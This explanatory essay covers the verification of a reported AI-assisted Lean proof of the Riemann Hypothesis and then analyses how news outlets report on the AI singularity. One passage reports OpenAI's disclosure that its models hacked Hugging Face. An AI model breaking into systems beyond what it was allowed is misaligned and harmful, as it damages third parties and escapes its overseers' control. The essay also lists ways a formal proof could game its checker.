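ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

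Alpöge says he found the proof late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days later he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He had tried to produce a version for human readers, but no referee could have read it. It ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

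#### How the checks work

Lean has two main parts, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares to a business and its auditor. A large program translates what a person or an AI has written into a very simple formal language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic. Only the kernel has to be free of mistakes, because it will reject any bad step, no matter what produced it.

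People can still cheat such a system, or fool themselves. An author might prove a slightly easier statement with the same name, add an unproved assumption, or exploit a bug in the kernel. Members of the Lean community (2025) discussed these dangers in December 2025 and wanted to test a tool called Comparator thoroughly before anyone urgently needed it.

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, answered them in a joint statement on 21 November. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the statement in full.

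| Question | How people checked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | The proof uses the definition already in Mathlib, which experts had examined and Alpöge did not write | Yes |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Yes |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition | Yes |
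| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, tested the exported proof | No sign of it |

Traditional peer review helped with the first question. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in a peer-reviewed journal sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have written that statement to suit Claude's proof.

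The last question is the hardest, because Lean has had bugs. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written separately. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument if standard set theory is sound. Checks by outsiders matter too, because the organisation that develops Lean has an interest in its success. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his own, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

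By 22 November, all 175,187 files had compiled, and independent checkers had accepted the whole proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian account of Sutherland's log, says that a repeat run of Lean's own kernel on the full export and one end-to-end check were still in progress. The verified result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions proposed for other functions.

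The evidence for the theorem is now very strong, and in one respect better than human referees could provide. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years checking it and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014. Checking the Riemann proof took about a day because it was already written as code.

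The check also removes one reason to doubt the proof. Alpöge announced his result the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and a successful proof is good publicity, but independent checkers would reject a false proof whatever the motive for announcing it.

#### What remains unchecked

Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as be certain of it. Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medallist, told *Nature* that once people properly understand the proof it could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results". Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told *Nature* that Alpöge's release was "garbled" and that Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes both. Their comments are compatible, because a proof can be correct and still be unreadable.

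De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Granville and argue that the code isn't a proof at all, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Rubinstein has already circulated a draft explanation of the methods. If he and others extract a readable argument, the result would become a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's standard without any change in what Claude had achieved.

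Lean can't show who did the work, which is the more serious gap for claims about the singularity. The code would be identical whether Claude supplied nearly all the ideas or only filled in the details. Alpöge says that he and Claude worked together for about six weeks and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore. To settle this, outsiders would need to see records of the conversations and any failed attempts, and to know how much computing power Claude used.

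Formal recognition will take much longer than the computer checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not have considered the proof for the prize before late 2028 even if a journal had published it at once.

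On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a second proof, an incomplete draft he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral adviser, finds it credible and sees no major gaps, but Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* notes that it has no Lean version. Referees will be able to read the argument but will have to find any mistakes themselves.

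## How science journalism reports the singularity

Most people learn about the singularity from news stories, which reporters often write within a day and without peer review. In July 2026, several outlets gave different explanations of Sam Altman's remark that we are now in the singularity.

### One remark, five definitions

ABC News and Mint reported the remark as news. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity* set out to explain the term. Live Science published a longer article some days later.

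| Outlet | What the singularity is | Whose views appear | Independent scientists asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, which brings rapid progress that may be hard to control | Altman, OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (from an earlier interview) | None |
| Mint | AI overtakes human intelligence and improves at a rate that people struggle to predict or control | Altman, OpenAI, the head of Hugging Face | None |
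| Khaleej Times | AI-driven progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it | Altman, OpenAI, "several researchers" | None named |
| International Business Times UK | AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself faster than people can predict or control | Altman, OpenAI, users of X, an old remark by Gary Marcus | None |
| Live Science | A threshold beyond which people can't predict or control technology | Musk, Altman, Crowcroft, Seth, Marcus, Bender and Hanna | Two: Crowcroft and Seth |

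These differences affect whether Altman was right. By ABC's definition, AI could reach the singularity while still worse than people at most things, as long as it was good at improving AI, whereas Mint's definition also requires it to overtake human intelligence. Mint and International Business Times UK both mentioned Altman's earlier prediction that this would happen by 2030, but neither asked whether he now thought it had happened.

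All five outlets mention a loss of control, which none of the four main definitions requires. This may be because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Every outlet reported the two events together, but only Live Science asked an outside expert whether they were connected. Crowcroft saw "no evidence" that they were, and described the logs as "a very tedious pile of script kiddie automation", meaning the work of an amateur who runs ready-made hacking tools.

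Khaleej Times had the best of the shorter reports. It linked the remark to Altman's 2025 essay and warned that he had not confirmed the arrival of AGI or endless self-improvement. The warning was sound, but it relied on unnamed researchers, so readers can't tell whether those researchers had a stake in the matter.

Live Science's article was the most thorough, but it blurred the distinction between AGI and the singularity. It presented AGI as the main trigger for the singularity, then used forecasts of AGI to suggest how far away the singularity might be. In the same article, Crowcroft complained about people who confuse the two.

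### The study of 8,000 predictions

Those forecasts came from what Live Science called "a 2025 study" of over 8,000 predictions. Live Science did not say who conducted the study, but its earlier article *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* had attributed it to Cem Dilmegani, principal analyst at AIMultiple, a company that advises businesses on technology. The study is a page on the company's website.

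Dilmegani, in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, reached a total of 8,590 predictions by adding together:

- 5,288 participants in ten surveys of AI researchers and experts
- 3,290 participants in four Metaculus questions
- 12 well-known entrepreneurs and researchers

Anyone can join Metaculus, so more than a third of the predictions may have come from people with no expertise in AI. Two similar questions, on weakly general and general AI, account for 3,037 of the predictions, and many forecasters probably answered both. The survey figures aren't reliable either. Dilmegani says Müller and Bostrom's survey had 550 participants, but that is roughly the number they invited, and only 170 replied.

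Surveys of this kind look for the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, so the date is the finding, not the 50%. In most of the surveys on Dilmegani's page, that date fell between 2040 and 2061. Live Science's earlier article instead reported a 50% probability that human-level AI would arrive "at some point between 2040 and 2061", which is a different claim. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 might give it a 30% chance of arriving before 2040 and only a 30% chance between 2040 and 2061.

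Dilmegani also misreported AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which put a 50% chance of AGI at 2047, not 2040. Live Science repeated the error and made it worse by saying that the survey suggested AGI "by 2040 at the latest". Even with the right year, "at the latest" would be wrong, because a 50% chance of AGI by then leaves a 50% chance that it comes later or never. The year 2026 in the headline came from people such as Amodei, not from the surveys.

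ZME Science described the total as predictions from 8,590 "scientists, entrepreneurs, and AI researchers", which turned the Metaculus users into experts.

AIMultiple says at least three of its own staff read each article, including the analyst who researched it and the principal analyst, in this case Dilmegani, but it doesn't claim that outsiders reviewed the page. AI developers also pay the company to test their products but can't influence the results, according to AIMultiple's *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis*. Nothing suggests that these payments affected the dates. Still, reporters had a better source in the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart published in a peer-reviewed journal.

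In a November 2026 version of *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani raised the total number of predictions to 10,000, corrected 2040 to 2047 and explained how he averages the predictions. These changes improve the page. However, he tells readers to expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s, although most of the page's surveys give dates between 2047 and 2061. He also still treats "singularity" as another name for AGI, so most of the 10,000 predictions aren't about a singularity in any sense that Kurzweil, Vinge, Good or Nordhaus meant.

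### A singularity measured in editing time

Another popular story was that a singularity would arrive by about 2030, based on data showing that translators were spending less time correcting machine translations. The story began with Translated, a translation company in Rome, whose chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented the data at a conference in 2022.

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* explains "time to edit", the number of seconds per word that a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine's translation. The company had records of over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds and would reach 1 second in around five years. Translated chose 1 second as its target because professionals take about that long per word to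 check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

The arithmetic is right. A fall of 1.5 seconds in about seven and a half years is 0.2 seconds a year, so falling another full second would take five years. But at that rate the time would reach zero five years later, and translators can't check text in no time at all, so the decline has to slow before then.

Translated suggests that the line is straight because each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources, which the industry has kept supplying. If so, the trend will last only as long as computing power, data and algorithms keep improving at that pace. Logrus Global, also in the translation industry, objects in *The path to signularity is not linear* that the extrapolation is "definitely incorrect" and expects progress to get harder.

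Translated's average excludes every sentence that the translators didn't edit, so it never includes a perfect translation. As machines improve, more of their sentences are excluded, leaving the ones they still get wrong. The average could therefore stay above one second even after machine translation had become nearly perfect.

The company also kept only translations into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which all have plenty of text for machines to learn from. If the average reached one second, it would show that machines translate into these six languages about as well as professionals do. That would be a major achievement, but a machine could do it without being able to design a better machine or run a company.

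Translated itself encouraged the larger claim. Translated (2022) wrote of "the singularity in translation", but its press release from the day before defined the singularity as the point at which "AI will equal human intelligence" (in MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT*, 2022). The company connected the two definitions by saying that many AI researchers consider translation the closest thing to AGI.

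Journalists then took the claim further. Futurism reported a singularity within seven years, though it noted that the prediction relied mainly on one number. The most extreme headline was PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*. Translated had in fact written that "machines won't ever replace humans" and expected requests for professional translation to grow at least tenfold. OKDIARIO later repeated the story with a new deadline, under the headline *This singularity could arrive in just four years*.

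The trade publication MultiLingual covered the same data more accurately. Its article *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* reported only that machines would probably match good professional translators within about six years.

### Scientists, origins and films

Headlines often credit "scientists" with views that few scientists have expressed. In February 2026 the Hungarian news site Origo wrote that researchers and experts had long debated when the singularity would arrive, but every date it gave came from Kurzweil. The only other expert it named, the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, expected a "hybrid future" of humans and machines and gave no date.

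YourTango's *Why Scientists Say Our World Will Be Unrecognizable By 2075* (2026) uses a better source, Müller and Bostrom's survey, but misreports it. The median respondent in the survey gave human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. The article reports that 10% of respondents expected the singularity by 2022 and that none expected it after 2075, treating a probability as a share of respondents and a 90% chance as unanimous certainty.

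Reporters also get the history wrong. Origo traced the term to quantum physics, but the technological sense borrows from mathematics and the physics of black holes. YourTango dated von Neumann's conversation with Ulam to 1958, a year after von Neumann died, and said the two men discussed the pace of progress in AI, though Ulam's sentence doesn't mention AI. Time's brief account was correct. It said that the word came from astrophysics and that Vinge attached it in the 1980s to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

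An error about a word's origin does little harm by itself, but it suggests the writer didn't check the rest. Film references can do more harm because they change what readers think the claim is. Mint illustrated the singularity with Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator* that becomes self-aware and decides that humanity is its greatest threat. Altman had claimed neither self-awareness nor hostility, and Eden complains about this confusion with film plots. Origo used a film more sensibly, to remind readers that the flying cars of *Back to the Future Part II* had not arrived on time.

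### IEEE Spectrum's special report

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity that avoided most of these faults. Its introduction, Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture*, described a sequence of events that readers could examine step by step: engineers build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence, machines then design smarter machines within weeks or days, and explosive economic growth follows.

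The magazine assigned each topic to people who had studied it. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about consciousness, and Robin Hanson wrote about economic growth. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks also contributed. Vinge described the signs that a singularity was coming, while the science writer John Horgan argued that nobody would recreate consciousness in a computer soon. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, also mentions a poster showing who was who in the debate.

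The report also included an outright rejection. In *Singular Simplicity*, which ran in the same issue as Vinge's essay, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". He thought its boldness helped it spread, because people tend to set aside their doubts about a claim that incredible.

Its weakness was its tone. Zorpette complained that the debate dwelt too much on avoiding death, but he opened with that subject himself and repeated the joke about the "rapture of the geeks". A reporter on a daily deadline can't commission a whole issue of essays but can question two scientists, as Live Science did.

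### Whom reporters quote

Researchers have studied news about AI in general much more than news about the singularity. They have often found that companies supply both the subject of a story and the people who comment on it.

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, published in December 2018, reports on eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

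A Tech Policy Press analysis of the New York Times's AI coverage found a stronger tilt towards industry, with 67% of the people quoted working in commercial technology. The "experts" the newspaper cited on what a technology could do were typically insiders, while it tended to present outside experts as sceptics or contrarians whatever they said. If repeated often enough, this makes any view other than the companies' look like an objection to the normal one.

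The section of the newspaper also makes a difference. *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (2024) gives the proportions of different kinds of source in each section, for stories on all subjects:

| Section | Corporate sources | Academic sources | Government sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 51% | Not given | 20% |
| Technology | 41% | 9% | 17% |
| Science | 10% | 40% | 19% |

ABC News ran its story about Altman in its business section and quoted only people from AI companies. Only Live Science, a science publication, asked academics. Five articles are too few to prove anything, but they fit the pattern.

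Even academic sources can come from a narrow group. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a study of thirty years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space and that only 6% of the experts were women.

Lack of time partly explains why product stories dominate this coverage. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that these stories were even more dominant in specialised technology outlets than in the general press. An earlier analysis found that five of Brazil's main technology sites each published an average of 50 articles a day. Reporters working at that speed rely on material from public relations agencies and repeat its claims.

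Relying on industry sources doesn't always make coverage favourable. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared AI stories across regions and found that North American news emphasised caution more than news elsewhere. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how negative the coverage was, and North American news was also more negative on other subjects. Readers there may therefore see negative stories about AI that quote only people who work for AI companies.

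Quoting people from these companies makes sense because they know the most about models that outsiders can't test. This is a problem when they are also the only people telling readers how important those models are.

### When scepticism misleads

Some journalists have avoided hype by treating the subject as a joke. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* called the 2008 Singularity Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful", suggested that Kurzweil might be repeating his claims to sell books and health food supplements, and said that nobody should take him seriously.

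Kurzweil's hopes of immortality deserve scepticism, and his forecast of computing power was too high, but his motives are not evidence about whether machines will one day do scientific research. Articles that present the singularity mainly as a promise of eternal life give readers good reason to doubt that promise, and many will assume the same reason applies to AI. Anyone who stopped following AI as a result would have been badly prepared for 2026, when AI models solved a range of open problems in mathematics and were probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

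The columnist in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* becomes suspicious whenever a forecaster predicts that the biggest event in human history will happen within the forecaster's own lifetime. That timing is a good reason to check for wishful thinking, but not to reject the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala looked for a related bias in predictions about AI, and their data did not support it. Rejecting all such forecasts would also rule out correct ones, because if the event ever happens, some of the people who predicted it will live to see it.

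Dismissive and excited stories alike often fail to say which singularity they mean. A reporter can reject Kurzweil's nanorobots and still take an intelligence explosion seriously, but only after distinguishing the two ideas.

### Checking a story

The general criteria for judging a claim about the singularity also apply to a news story about one. A few further checks take only minutes:

1. Find the sentence that defines the singularity and see whose definition it is. In the July 2026 stories, the reporters supplied the definitions and Altman did not.
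2. Look for a named person who understands the subject and has no stake in the company or in a rival. Phrases such as "several researchers" don't count.
3. Open the original source. YourTango's link for "many studies" leads to Dilmegani's web page.
4. Ask what a percentage refers to. International Business Times UK mentioned an 11% chance on Polymarket, a betting site, but the bet was on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, not on a singularity.
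5. Extend any trend line well past the predicted date and see whether the result is still possible.
6. Check the age of the facts as well as the date on the page. Dilmegani's November 2026 version states that models such as Claude Opus 5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly an hour. The May 2025 version has the same sentence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which it was roughly true. METR had since measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 5.
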